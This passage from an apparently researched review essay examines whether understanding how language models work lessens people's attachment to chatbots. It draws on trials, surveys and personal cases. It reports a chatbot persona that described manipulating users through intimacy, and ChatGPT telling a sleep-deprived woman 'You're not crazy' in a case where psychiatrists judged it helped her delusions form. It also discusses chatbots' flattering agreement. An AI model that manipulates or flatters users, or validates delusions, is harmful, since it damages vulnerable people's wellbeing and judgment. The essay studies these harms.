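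This helps to explain why the companion video raised viewers' ratings when human-like wording mostly didn't. Its narrator made claims, such as that a language model develops the ability to show compassion, and viewers who believed them had a reason to give higher ratings. By the same logic, a lesson is more likely to change what adults believe if it includes claims about what a chatbot can and can't do than if it only describes how the chatbot works in mechanical terms. But neither wording experiment measured feelings towards a chatbot, and years of reading that a chatbot "thinks" could have an effect that a single session doesn't.

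### The missing trial

There appears to be no published trial, at least in the computer-science literature, in which researchers explained to adults how a language model works and then properly measured their attachment to a chatbot, closeness to it or dependence on it. Chen and colleagues measured none of these, but they name emotional support among the uses that future studies should examine. The experimental evidence on whether understanding reduces attachment in adults is therefore indirect.

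Experiments that change the chatbot instead of the user show that it is quite easy to alter how close people feel to it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them about 20 years old, talk to several versions of a chatbot, each given different written instructions. About half of the participants met versions that varied in warmth and competence. The warmer versions made people feel closer to the chatbot, even though everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The warmest version was also rated 1.3 points more human-like than the coldest on a seven-point scale, whereas the companion video raised a similar rating by only about half a point. The comparison is rough, because people who meet a cold chatbot and a warm one within the same hour will notice the contrast.

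Lessons could still matter if they made people less inclined to see the chatbot as human. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), among people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days, those who anthropomorphized it more reported more effects on their relationships with family and friends. People with a stronger desire for social connection were also more likely to anthropomorphize it, as the three-factor theory predicts. But as in the 2023 robot experiment, the researchers couldn't randomly assign anthropomorphism, so it may not have caused these effects. A lesson would also have to reduce anthropomorphism, which the machine video didn't do.

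In the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, 45 active users had higher attachment scores at the end, but 21 of them denied having developed an emotional attachment. They said this was because of the chatbot's unnatural style, text-only interface and limited emotional intelligence. Those who did feel attached mentioned its understanding, its non-judgmental manner and the comfort it gave them. Both groups were describing what the chatbot was like to talk to. If these are the real reasons, better chatbots will weaken the first group's resistance, whatever people know about how language models work. But people are not always good judges of why they feel as they do, so a trial that tested this directly would be more convincing.

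Such a trial would need participants who are already somewhat attached, to avoid another floor effect. Most people in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, scored near the bottom of the dependence scale. Researchers could recruit regular users of companion chatbots and randomly assign them to one of three videos of equal length. One would explain next-word prediction, another would explain how training on people's preferences makes a chatbot agreeable, and the third would cover an unrelated topic. They would measure attachment before the video, straight afterwards and again a month or two later, because an effect that lasted only a few hours would be of little use.

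Detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 people per group, according to the formula from the Dutch experiment. Measuring attachment beforehand reduces this number, because it accounts for much of the variation between people. If the scores before and after have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the trial would need about 200 people per group (390 × 0.51), or 600 across three groups, which is roughly the size of the second experiment by Chen and colleagues. The harder part would be keeping people until the last questionnaire, since most of those who enrolled in the trial by Fang and colleagues didn't finish it.

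## Surveys and group comparisons

Until someone runs such a trial, the next best evidence comes from comparing people who know a lot about AI with people who know little. If understanding protects people, those who know more should on average be less attached and more careful. Surveys can test this in thousands of people, including the heavy users whom short experiments mostly miss. But because people aren't randomly assigned their knowledge, the groups also differ in schooling, work and how much they enjoy new technology, and any of these could explain a difference in how they treat a chatbot.

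### AI as magic

The best survey evidence that knowledge makes people warier of AI comes from the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). The researchers measured people's AI literacy objectively, with multiple-choice tests, and asked how willing they were to use AI. Those who knew less tended to be more willing. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior managers at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the knowledgeable ones.

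Most of the results were in the opposite direction. The correlations in the table are on a scale from −1 to 1, and a negative one means people who knew more were less keen. They were calculated from the published t statistics using the formula r = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom).

| Participants | Questions in the test | What the researchers asked about | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
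| 234 undergraduates | 25 | Using a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | 17 | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | 25 | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17 | Welcoming AI products in general | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

In the sample of US adults, people who got ten more questions right rated their preference for AI about one point lower on average on a seven-point scale, a fair-sized difference. The correlation of −0.07 is tiny, and literacy accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in how much those people welcomed AI products.

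The link was strongest for tasks that seem to need something distinctly human, such as a sense of humour. To test this, Tully and colleagues gave each of another 1,006 people one of two lists of ten tasks. Both lists covered the same fields, but one had tasks like writing an opinionated editorial and the other had tasks like checking a news outlet's sources. People who got six more of the 17 questions right rated their preference for AI about 0.7 points lower for the human-seeming tasks and about 0.5 points higher for the others.

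Greater knowledge therefore went with less enthusiasm for AI in roles that seem to call for a person, not for AI in general. Comforting someone after a bad day is presumably one of those roles. If the pattern extends to it, people who know little about AI should be the most open to a companion chatbot. But Tully and colleagues didn't ask about companionship, and being open to a product is very different from being attached to it.

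The proposed explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. Someone who thinks that judging jokes takes a sense of humour will be amazed when a computer can do it, while someone who knows about pattern matching will be less amazed. People with low scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". They were also keener on AI even though they thought it was less capable and feared it more, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring what attracts people to AI from what they believe about it.

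The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the link itself. In a mediation analysis like the one in the 2023 robot experiment, the sense of magic accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link among the US adults. Tully and colleagues also tried to change the sense of magic directly by describing AI-generated songs to 1,032 people as either enchanting and magical or practical and efficient. They then asked how likely participants were to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. If the explanation is right, literacy should have mattered more after the magical description. The difference was in that direction but could easily have been due to chance.

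### What the tests measured

None of the 42 questions in the two tests is about how a language model produces text. One is about the purpose of a security standard for payment cards, and another is about which of four things doesn't run on AI (the answer is a basic calculator). Some cover training data and machine learning, but a high score mostly reflects general knowledge of digital technology. An afternoon's lesson on next-token prediction would hardly change the score, so the studies don't show what effect such a lesson would have. Tully and colleagues say they measured AI literacy instead of teaching it because it is hard to change in a short time.

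Careless answers could also produce a link like this. Someone who clicks at random gets about four of the 17 questions right and averages 3 on a five-point scale of AI use. The online workers averaged about 1.8 on that scale, so a few random clickers would make low scorers appear to use AI more. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Random clickers would also fail a quiz on history and biology, but the link with AI literacy remained when the researchers controlled for scores on such a quiz and other characteristics.

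A comparison of 27 countries found a similar pattern, with the public more positive about AI in countries with fewer AI specialists. The difference shrank by about 40% after the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy. The people polled weren't the specialists, so the comparison doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes an individual less positive about it.

There is also contrary evidence about use. Warner (2025), in *Student Use of Large Language Models (LLMs) and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 80 students at the University of Utah and measured their AI literacy with a marked test and self-ratings. More literate students reported using language models more. Her sample is small, but she asked about coursework, whereas Tully and colleagues asked the online workers about a mixture of products that included image generators and sleep apps. Students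 who know what a language model is good at may well find more uses for it, as the findings on source-checking would suggest.

### Literacy and attachment

Studies that measure both AI literacy and attachment are rarer and mostly rely on self-ratings. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, lists six studies of psychological and emotional dependence, only one of which looked at anything like technical knowledge.

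In the largest relevant survey, *Seeking With Sentiment*, Zhang and Sreepada (2026) questioned 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. The survey took place in the summer of 2025. Participants rated their emotional bond with AI on four seven-point scales and averaged 2.7, so most were not strongly attached. They also rated their own AI literacy by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, for instance that they were skilled at using AI in their everyday work.

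Zhang and Sreepada found that people who felt more attached to AI also trusted it more, but that this link was weaker among people who rated their own AI literacy highly. One extra point of attachment went with 0.35 points more trust among people whose self-rated literacy was one standard deviation below average, and 0.27 points more among those one standard deviation above. The link was still more than three-quarters as strong in the more literate group, so the researchers go too far in concluding that literate users' trust in AI doesn't depend on their feelings.

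Literate users also trusted AI *more* overall, and their attachment was more strongly linked to asking AI about health and politics. Once trust was taken into account, attachment had a modest link with asking about health among people with high self-rated literacy, but no detectable link among those with low literacy. Zhang and Sreepada suggest that literate people are better able to use AI for complicated subjects. That may be true, but feeling competent enough to ask a chatbot about chest pain does not obviously make an attached user safer.

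A smaller survey gives even less support to the idea that literacy creates emotional distance. *Exploring the Therapeutic Potential of ChatGPT* (2025) covers 234 adults who used language models. More literate participants saw ChatGPT as more empathetic, useful, trustworthy and safe. Literacy one standard deviation higher went with ratings of these therapeutic qualities almost half a standard deviation higher (standardised coefficient 0.46). Skill at writing prompts had a similar but weaker link. It is unclear from the conference abstract whether participants took a test or rated themselves. If they rated themselves, people who like ChatGPT may have given high marks to both the chatbot and their own ability to use it.

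The participants also described ChatGPT as "not a therapist", so knowing its limits evidently didn't stop them from finding it comforting. Skilled users may even get more comfort from it because they know how to ask for replies that help them. If so, teaching people to use chatbots well would give them more reason to come back.

### Why self-ratings mislead

Attachment may also raise literacy, or using a chatbot may raise both. Our nurse has talked to the chatbot on the night bus for a year. She has learned how to phrase a question, when to start a new conversation and which topics make the chatbot preachy, so she would now rate her literacy higher. She would also be more attached. A survey would show high literacy alongside high attachment, even though both came from the same conversations and her knowledge didn't cause her attachment. This could also explain why people who rated their literacy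 higher ended the MIT and OpenAI trial slightly more dependent.

Researchers try to deal with such problems by holding other characteristics constant, but the result depends on which ones they choose. In *Addicted to AI?*, a study of trainee teachers, self-rated literacy at first seemed unrelated to dependence on generative AI. Once the researchers accounted for trust in AI and social norms, trainees with higher self-rated literacy were less dependent.

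A simplified case with only one other characteristic shows how this can happen. If all the measures are in standard deviations, the link between literacy and dependence with trust held constant is

b = (r_LD − r_LT × r_TD) / (1 − r_LT²)

where r_LD is the plain correlation between literacy and dependence, r_LT the one between literacy and trust, and r_TD the one between trust and dependence. Suppose literacy and dependence are uncorrelated, and trust has a correlation of 0.4 with each of them. Then b = (0 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about −0.19. Literacy looks protective among people who trust AI equally, but the literate also trust AI more, and the two tendencies cancel out.

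The better estimate depends on why AI-literate people trust AI more. If enthusiasts exaggerate both their trust and their knowledge, holding trust constant removes some of the exaggeration, and −0.19 is closer to the truth. But if learning about AI *makes* people trust it, the extra trust is part of a lesson's effect, and the lesson would not change dependence. The second explanation is plausible because the machine video made viewers feel more positive about language models.

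The trainee teachers also rated their literacy near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to study. The researchers recommend adding tests and records of what people do. Impulsiveness and a humanlike attachment to the AI predicted dependence better than beliefs about it did, so literacy may be a minor influence even when researchers measure it well.

*AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* reports a more encouraging result for literacy. Students who depended more on AI were also more likely to use it for escape, company and entertainment, but this link was weaker among those who rated their literacy higher. Self-rated literacy made no detectable difference to the link between dependence and practical use. This may mean that students who feel knowledgeable depend on AI more for work than for comfort. But the students again rated their own literacy,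 so we don't know how much they understood.

### Heavy users and people who want company

People who use a chatbot often don't necessarily understand how it works. In Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming's 2023 survey of 300 US adults, 67% attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. The researchers had expected heavy users to come to see it as a tool. Colombatto told McKenzie (2024), in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that they don't know whether using ChatGPT gives people this impression or whether people who already have it use ChatGPT more. The University of Waterloo announcement of the study mentions following the same people over time as a future project, which would help to decide between these explanations.

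Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. More frequent users of companion apps such as Replika tended to rate ChatGPT as more conscious. On a scale from 1 to 100, people who used such apps about once a week rated it roughly 22 points higher than people who never did. Use of ordinary chatbots, including ChatGPT itself, had no detectable link with the rating.

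This makes it less likely that talking to any chatbot gradually persuades people that it is conscious. Perhaps companion apps have this effect because their makers design them to act like friends, or perhaps people who readily see minds in machines are drawn to them. Still, Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier study in which just three answers from ChatGPT raised people's ratings of its mental capacities. But 43% of their own participants denied that ChatGPT had any consciousness, up from 33% in a sample a year earlier, when fewer people were used to chatbots. The two samples may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that familiarity makes people more sceptical.

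A randomised trial can prevent differences in who chooses to use a chatbot from skewing the results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, 155 people remained, and the Replika group did not differ detectably from the word-game group in loneliness, social health or relationships. With just under 80 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller effects.

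The trial also gives a better idea of who sees a chatbot as human. Before learning which activity they would do, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company. This desire for connection correlated at 0.40 with how much they later anthropomorphized Replika. The chatbot can't have caused the desire, because they hadn't used it in the study yet. Loneliness at the start correlated at only 0.03 with anthropomorphism. This is compatible with the three-factor theory, because a lonely person may have given up on company or may distrust other people. A school that used loneliness to decide which pupils should get extra help might therefore miss those most likely to see a chatbot as human.

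Guingrich and Graziano did not test what participants knew about AI. They measured affinity for technology, but it was not among the significant predictors of anthropomorphism when they searched through 29 characteristics. Existing attitudes were significant predictors. People who already had positive feelings about AI, or thought it could plan and act for itself, were more likely to see Replika as human. With 78 people in the Replika group, a search through so many characteristics can only suggest ideas for later studies. Because the researchers first measured anthropomorphism after a week of use, we can't tell whether using Replika increased it.

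### AI researchers and the public

If knowing how AI works settled whether it has feelings, AI researchers should nearly all agree on the answer. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults the same questions about subjective experience in AI (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The table gives the median answers.

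| Chance that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| In May 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The researchers were a little more sceptical than the public about current systems, but less likely to say that AI would never have experiences. Their average estimate of the chance that some AI system already had experiences in 2024 was 12%, while the median was 1%, so a minority must have thought it reasonably likely. These people presumably understood next-token prediction, so people who know the mechanism can still disagree about whether a system has experiences.

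The two groups disagreed more clearly about which abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no ability in the survey that most of the researchers thought required it. Someone who believes that only a feeling being could be a good therapist, and who finds that a chatbot helps her, has a reason to conclude that it feels something. A researcher who doesn't share that belief can find the same conversation just as helpful without drawing that conclusion.

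This is close to the pattern that Tully and colleagues found with their knowledge tests. It suggests that teaching people that a program can do a task without the qualities a person would need for it would be more useful than telling them "it has no feelings". That lesson would give people less reason to infer that a machine is kind because its reply is kind, and it wouldn't require a claim about whether the machine is conscious. It might not weaken attachment, which Dreksler and colleagues didn't measure. AI researchers also differ from the public in education, occupation and often nationality, so their training may not be the only reason for the difference between the groups.

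### Overtrust among people with AI training

Overtrust needs separate evidence, because people who say they trust a chatbot don't always follow its advice. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and let them change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When it contradicted their first answer, they switched 58% of the time, which didn't change their overall accuracy.

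People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. Frequent users of companion apps took its advice slightly less often. The people who seem most at risk of attachment may therefore not be the ones who follow a chatbot's factual errors. But believing that a chatbot has feelings might affect people's decisions more on personal matters, such as whether to leave a husband, than on factual questions about populations.

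Training in AI doesn't reliably make people more critical either. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI judged a robot's explanations of its actions. One version of the robot gave only unexplained numbers, and both groups put unjustified faith in them. People without AI training tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence, while those with training assumed they could use them to find out what had gone wrong. The study shows how training can give people different reasons to trust a machine, though it measured impressions of the explanations, not whether people acted on bad advice.

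People who think they understand AI may be especially prone to overconfidence. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

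However, the participants rated their own AI literacy, and this could create much of the link, because people who overestimate their knowledge of neural networks are likely to overestimate their scores on a logic test too. The result is a good reason not to treat self-rated literacy as a sign of safety, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. To show that, researchers would need to compare participants' estimates with their scores on a proper knowledge test or, better still, teach one group about AI and not another.

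The relationship may not be linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft and could revise their answers after advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little more background were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. The bias levelled off among people with the most background. If teaching had the same effect as these differences in background, a short introductory course could bring a sceptical beginner to the level where overtrust is greatest. The study compared people who already differed in background, so a course might not have that effect. But the possibility is a good reason to test whether students follow wrong answers after a lesson, as well as whether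 they can explain how the system works.

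## Informed users and experts who became attached

Survey averages can easily hide individual cases, such as a software engineer who understands language models well and falls in love with one anyway. Several people with that kind of background have described becoming attached. If even one of their accounts is accurate, knowledge alone isn't enough to prevent attachment.

Such cases can't show how common attachment is among informed users, or whether knowledge lowers the risk. Suppose that 1,000 people who understand language models and 10,000 who don't all use the same companion chatbot, and that 2% of the first group and 6% of the second become strongly attached. The informed users would have a third of the risk, but 20 of them would still be attached. Those 20 would be more likely than the 600 attached people in the other group to publish an essay about it, because they belong to forums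 where people discuss AI and their stories are surprising. Someone who read only the informed users' essays might conclude that knowledge increases the risk. Comparing the risks requires counts of attached and unattached people in both groups, and personal accounts provide only a partial count of the informed users who became attached.

The accounts are better evidence of what people did with their knowledge once their feelings began to conflict with it.

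### An engineer falls for Charlotte

In January 2023, a self-taught software engineer wrote on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and the dangers of AI, that he had become attached to a language model. He had worked in technology for more than a decade, ran a small startup and had studied AI safety for a few years. He knew how language models worked and thought of them as "stupid autocompletes".

He was depressed after a bad year and had just come out of a relationship when he tried Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. He created one called Charlotte with a single line describing her as an advanced AI that provided "the ultimate GFE" (girlfriend experience). He expected flattery and soon to get bored. Instead, Charlotte discussed free will and personal identity with him and answered his sarcasm with sarcasm, which he values in friends. He talked to her for hours without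 a break and fell in love within days.

He knew throughout that Charlotte was an AI. For a while, he thought of her as an autocomplete and also enjoyed her company more than that of 99% of people. He resolved the conflict by changing his view of what a person is. He reasoned that Charlotte was a character running on the language model, not the model itself, and that a human self is likewise a story that brain cells tell themselves. He concluded that either both of them existed or neither did. From then on, he credited her personality with everything brilliant she wrote and blamed the technology for her mistakes.

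People who recommend teaching how language models work as protection against attachment assume that users become attached because they believe someone is there. In his case, the attachment seems to have come first and the belief afterwards, while his knowledge of how the models work stayed the same. A lesson on next-token prediction would have covered what he already knew.

His skills even gave him ways to pursue the relationship that a less technical user would not have had. Charlotte forgot what he had told her half an hour earlier, because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at a time. He planned to train another model on their saved conversations and to work on a design with a better memory.

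His feelings changed when he restarted the conversation with the same opening line. This time, Charlotte talked like an escort at the end of a shift and described how she used people's feelings of comfort and intimacy to manipulate them. He knew that the model was probably imitating stories about evil machines, but it still shocked him. When he told her what he had been going through, she replied that people often fall in love with the idea of a perfect AI partner, and he easily confirmed this online. The unpleasant change in her behaviour and the discovery that his experience was common helped him, though he learned nothing from either about how language models work. He then stopped talking to her, but went back when a comment on his post tempted him.

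### Replies that contradict each other

One reader, who had spent hundreds of hours with language models, blamed the chat window. Some other interfaces let the user generate several continuations from the same point and follow any of them. The reader thought seeing these alternatives "destroys the illusion" of a person with settled thoughts.

The engineer had already seen something similar. Character.AI let him generate different replies to the same message, and he had noticed that they sometimes contradicted each other. He decided this was normal, because he too might have answered differently if someone had sneezed or one of his neurons had misfired. He told Charlotte what she had written in other versions of the conversation, and she replied that it made sense. One of the Harvard students who saw ten answers from GPT-4 had reasoned similarly.

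The reader then made a better argument, that a sneeze might change what a woman says next, but not whether she is a woman or whether she was lying a minute ago. Different branches of a chatbot conversation can disagree about both, because the model makes up such facts as it writes. Knowing this is more useful than knowing only that a model predicts words. The engineer replied that he could still love "an amnesiac and schizophrenic person", and warned that people are good at explaining things away when they have a strong reason to.

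The same reader seems to have written in a later comment that they had never fallen in love with a particular character in this way, but had felt intense emotions towards several and often felt better understood by them than by almost any human.

Another commenter complained that the engineer had ignored the contradictions and never challenged Charlotte. To show what a challenge could reveal, someone asked her how to bring a dead cow back to life, and she suggested a necromancer. But a third commenter pointed out that the engineer already knew she was an AI, so he had no reason to prove it, and that he was willingly deceiving himself for the sake of the experience. The engineer said this was exactly what he had struggled to put into words. It resembles Walton's account of make-believe, in which people enjoying a game don't look for evidence that it is one.

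His account is fairly credible. He wrote it soon after the events, and another forum member who had known him for a long time confirmed his background and his interest in AI safety. But he wrote it as a warning, and he admits that he tried to keep it lively. He also cautions readers against putting too much weight on his depression and break-up, although these may have mattered as much as anything Charlotte wrote.

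One commenter was confident that he would never fall for a chatbot. The engineer answered that he used to say the same thing. The commenter correctly objected that this reply could be used against anyone who claimed to be immune, including people who really were. People who try a companion chatbot and feel nothing also rarely write about it.

### Maple, the "stochastic parrot"

Knowledge seems to have been more useful to the autistic user with an interest in AI governance who wrote *Reflections on AI Companionship and Rational Vulnerability*. The author first used ChatGPT's voice mode for help with organising tasks, and gradually turned it into an anime character called Maple. The author always regarded Maple as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. But as OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory and conversations became more continuous,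 the author began to respond with warmth and to use the conversations as a kind of therapy.

The author kept seeing human therapists instead of replacing them with Maple. The essay explains that a chatbot's constant agreement can reinforce a user's existing opinions, and the author began to distrust comfort that came without disagreement. The author had called companion apps a lifeline in an earlier article, but found that enthusiasm a little naive after learning more about AI and its ethical problems. By this account, the author stayed attached to Maple but, with more knowledge, became more careful about what to use it for. The helpful knowledge was about flattery, which the author could recognise in Maple's replies, and had little to do with next-token prediction.

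Some of what the author knew increased the attachment. The essay argues that Maple might one day become a sentient superintelligence, and that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of this can justify some devotion now. Someone who had never read about superintelligence would be unlikely to think of this argument.

A forum moderator remarked that this was probably the second post of its kind that week and wondered whether to move any others to a separate thread. The remark suggests that such experiences weren't unique, but it isn't enough to estimate how many informed users have them.

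### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Before he met Charlotte, the engineer had thought Blake Lemoine must have gone mad. Lemoine worked at Google, where he tested an experimental language model called LaMDA for discriminatory language. In June 2022, he told the *Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Google said its specialists had reviewed his evidence and found that it didn't support the claim. The company put him on leave and dismissed him the following month.

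Lemoine knew LaMDA was a computer program, but said it didn't matter whether a person had a brain or a billion lines of code. He said there was no scientific way to settle the question and that his opinion came from his religious beliefs. His disagreement with Google was therefore about capacity knowledge, and a lesson on how the model worked wouldn't have settled it.

Lemoine is a clear example of a technical expert who believed that a language model had feelings, but a weaker example of one who became attached. Some of what he did, such as arguing that Google should get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, would make sense for anyone who believed it was sentient, whether or not they were fond of it. Before he lost access to his work account, he also wrote to colleagues that LaMDA was "a sweet kid" and asked them to take good care of it, which sounds like affection. Nobody measured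 how close he felt to it or whether he missed it.

The engineer came to sympathise with Lemoine only after talking to Charlotte. Lemoine's published conversations with LaMDA had never impressed him, and he thought other people would probably be just as unmoved by his own chats with Charlotte. If so, an expert who feels nothing when reading someone else's chat logs might still be affected by a conversation tailored to the expert's own interests.

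### The case of Ms. A

A psychiatric case from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) shows that someone with technical knowledge can develop much more serious false beliefs. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who reported extensive experience with language models and a "firm understanding" of how such technologies work. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a UCSF article by López González, also mentions that she had worked on language models. But she had never used a chatbot, and the case report doesn't describe any test of what she knew.

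One woman began using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, after being on call and going 36 hours without sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her about "digital resurrection tools". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy." A few hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

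The delusions went away with treatment, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her other medication, which included a stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, called it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy and for advice about whether a boy liked her. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, and she needed another three days in hospital.

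This case can't show what the chatbot caused, because too many other factors could have contributed. Ms. A had a history of depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had slept very little before both episodes. She also described a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis brought on partly by lack of sleep. ChatGPT largely didn't encourage the second set of delusions, which suggests that its role may have been more coincidental than causal. But the psychiatrists concluded from the first episode's chat logs that the chatbot had helped the delusions to form and wasn't just their subject, as a television might have been.

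Psychosis is also different from attachment. Ms. A longed for her brother, and at first she treated the chatbot as a way to reach him. Her later conversations with "Alfred" look more like an ordinary bond, but the report doesn't record whether she felt close to it. Her case shows only that technical knowledge didn't prevent delusions in someone who was exhausted and had several other risk factors. Pierre and colleagues nevertheless include better AI literacy among the preventive measures that researchers should study. AI literacy might help other people, or help in a different form, such as a warning that chatbots tend to agree with strange ideas and that it's best not to discuss them with a chatbot after two nights without sleep.

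### The people who built and studied robots

Turkle had felt drawn to Cog herself several years before she and her colleagues introduced children to it. In *Flesh and Machines*, Rodney Brooks, whose laboratory built the robot, quotes her description of an early visit. Cog turned its head to follow her, and she was embarrassed to find that this made her happy. She started competing with another visitor for its attention. She had always mentally put quotation marks around "creatures" when Brooks used the word for his robots, but now found that she no longer did. She was still sceptical about the project, but had behaved "as though in the presence of another being".

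This was one short visit, and feeling pleased when a robot looks at you is very different from needing its company. That reaction is closer to the trembling on Gendler's glass walkway. People who worked with the robot may have had the same reaction. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks describes his surprise that a system "with very little content inside it" felt eerily human to people, apparently including some of his graduate students.

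Cynthia Breazeal's bond with Kismet lasted much longer. She led the team that designed the robot and was its chief programmer, so few people can have known more about how it worked. When she finished her doctorate, she had to leave Kismet behind because it belonged to the laboratory that had paid for it. Turkle (2004) writes in *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?* that Breazeal felt the loss sharply and that building a new Kismet would not have been the same. Others also found it hard to separate them. In *Diary*, Turkle (2006) recalls a ten-year-old who objected that "Cynthia is Kismet's mother".

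Turkle writes that Breazeal's connection to Kismet might be called maternal, but this is Turkle's own comparison. Breazeal did think of the robot as more than a mere machine, and Turkle reports that she was concerned about the moral status of robots. But her sense of loss doesn't require any mistake about what Kismet was. A boatbuilder who has to sell a boat after five years of work on it may be miserable without thinking that the boat will miss her. Breazeal acquired her knowledge and her attachment during the same years of work, so there is no reason to expect that one weakened the other.

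Turkle also came to doubt her own explanation of why students who knew that ELIZA was a program wanted to confide in it. As Weizenbaum's young colleague, she had tried to reassure him that they were only talking to it "as if" it were a person, and that it was no more threatening than a diary. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) suggests that the students may not have been pretending and "may just have been happy to talk to a machine", perhaps trusting it because they didn't trust the people who would have understood them. A 74-year-old nursing-home resident in one of her later studies wished his robot doll were a bit smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot that "wouldn't criticise me".

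For people like him, knowing that they are talking to a machine is part of the attraction. If reminded that nobody is there, they would take it to mean that nobody is judging them.

### "Just lines of code"

Members of online companion communities often explain their feelings without claiming that a chatbot is a person. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who used an app to role-play as a prince protected by a female knight. He noticed he was spending more and more time in that world, so he uninstalled the app for his family's sake, and then felt empty. He knew the knight was "just lines of code" and that her picture wasn't real. "But the emotions were," he wrote. Knowing this hadn't prevented his attachment, and he decided to leave without learning anything new about the software.

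The researchers collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about companions and chatbots. They analysed about 800 in which people discussed losing a companion or giving one up, continuing until new posts stopped adding new themes. They also report more than 80,000 posts about such endings, but a language model selected these and probably included too many. When the researchers read 500 random posts themselves, 10% were about endings, which would suggest about 31,000 in the whole collection. These are numbers of posts, not people, and someone who stopped using a chatbot without regret had little reason to write one.

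Many users distinguished between their companion and the software it ran on. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," which is a companion app. Others exported their chat logs and character descriptions to recreate a companion elsewhere, much as the engineer had planned to with Charlotte. This has some technical basis, because a chatbot's character depends partly on the text the model receives, and a user can copy that text into another product. But a different model will respond to the same text differently, so the result may be disappointing.

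Knowing how to restore a lost companion can also prolong the distress. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought they could reverse a loss tended to keep trying, while those who saw it as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into the software, even though they knew the companion wasn't real and would soon "glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction and couldn't stop. Someone who didn't know how to save a conversation might have given up sooner, but would perhaps have been just as unhappy.

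The researchers also found that people who strongly anthropomorphized their companions tended to describe more intense grief. They judged anthropomorphism from users' language, such as a personal name, "she" instead of "it", or words like "partner". The father called his knight "she" in the same sentence in which he called her lines of code. Such words are probably a better sign of affection than of belief in a mind, so it isn't surprising that people who used them described more grief. The finding is therefore probably weaker evidence than it seems that attachment depends on seeing a mind in the machine.

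### Changed and retired models

Companies can change or remove a chatbot without asking its users. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their companions as "lobotomized". When a companion app called Soulmate shut down later that year, some users held digital funerals. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Soulmate users wavered between seeing the closure as the end of a product, a break-up and an actual death. These users evidently still knew that the companion was a product.

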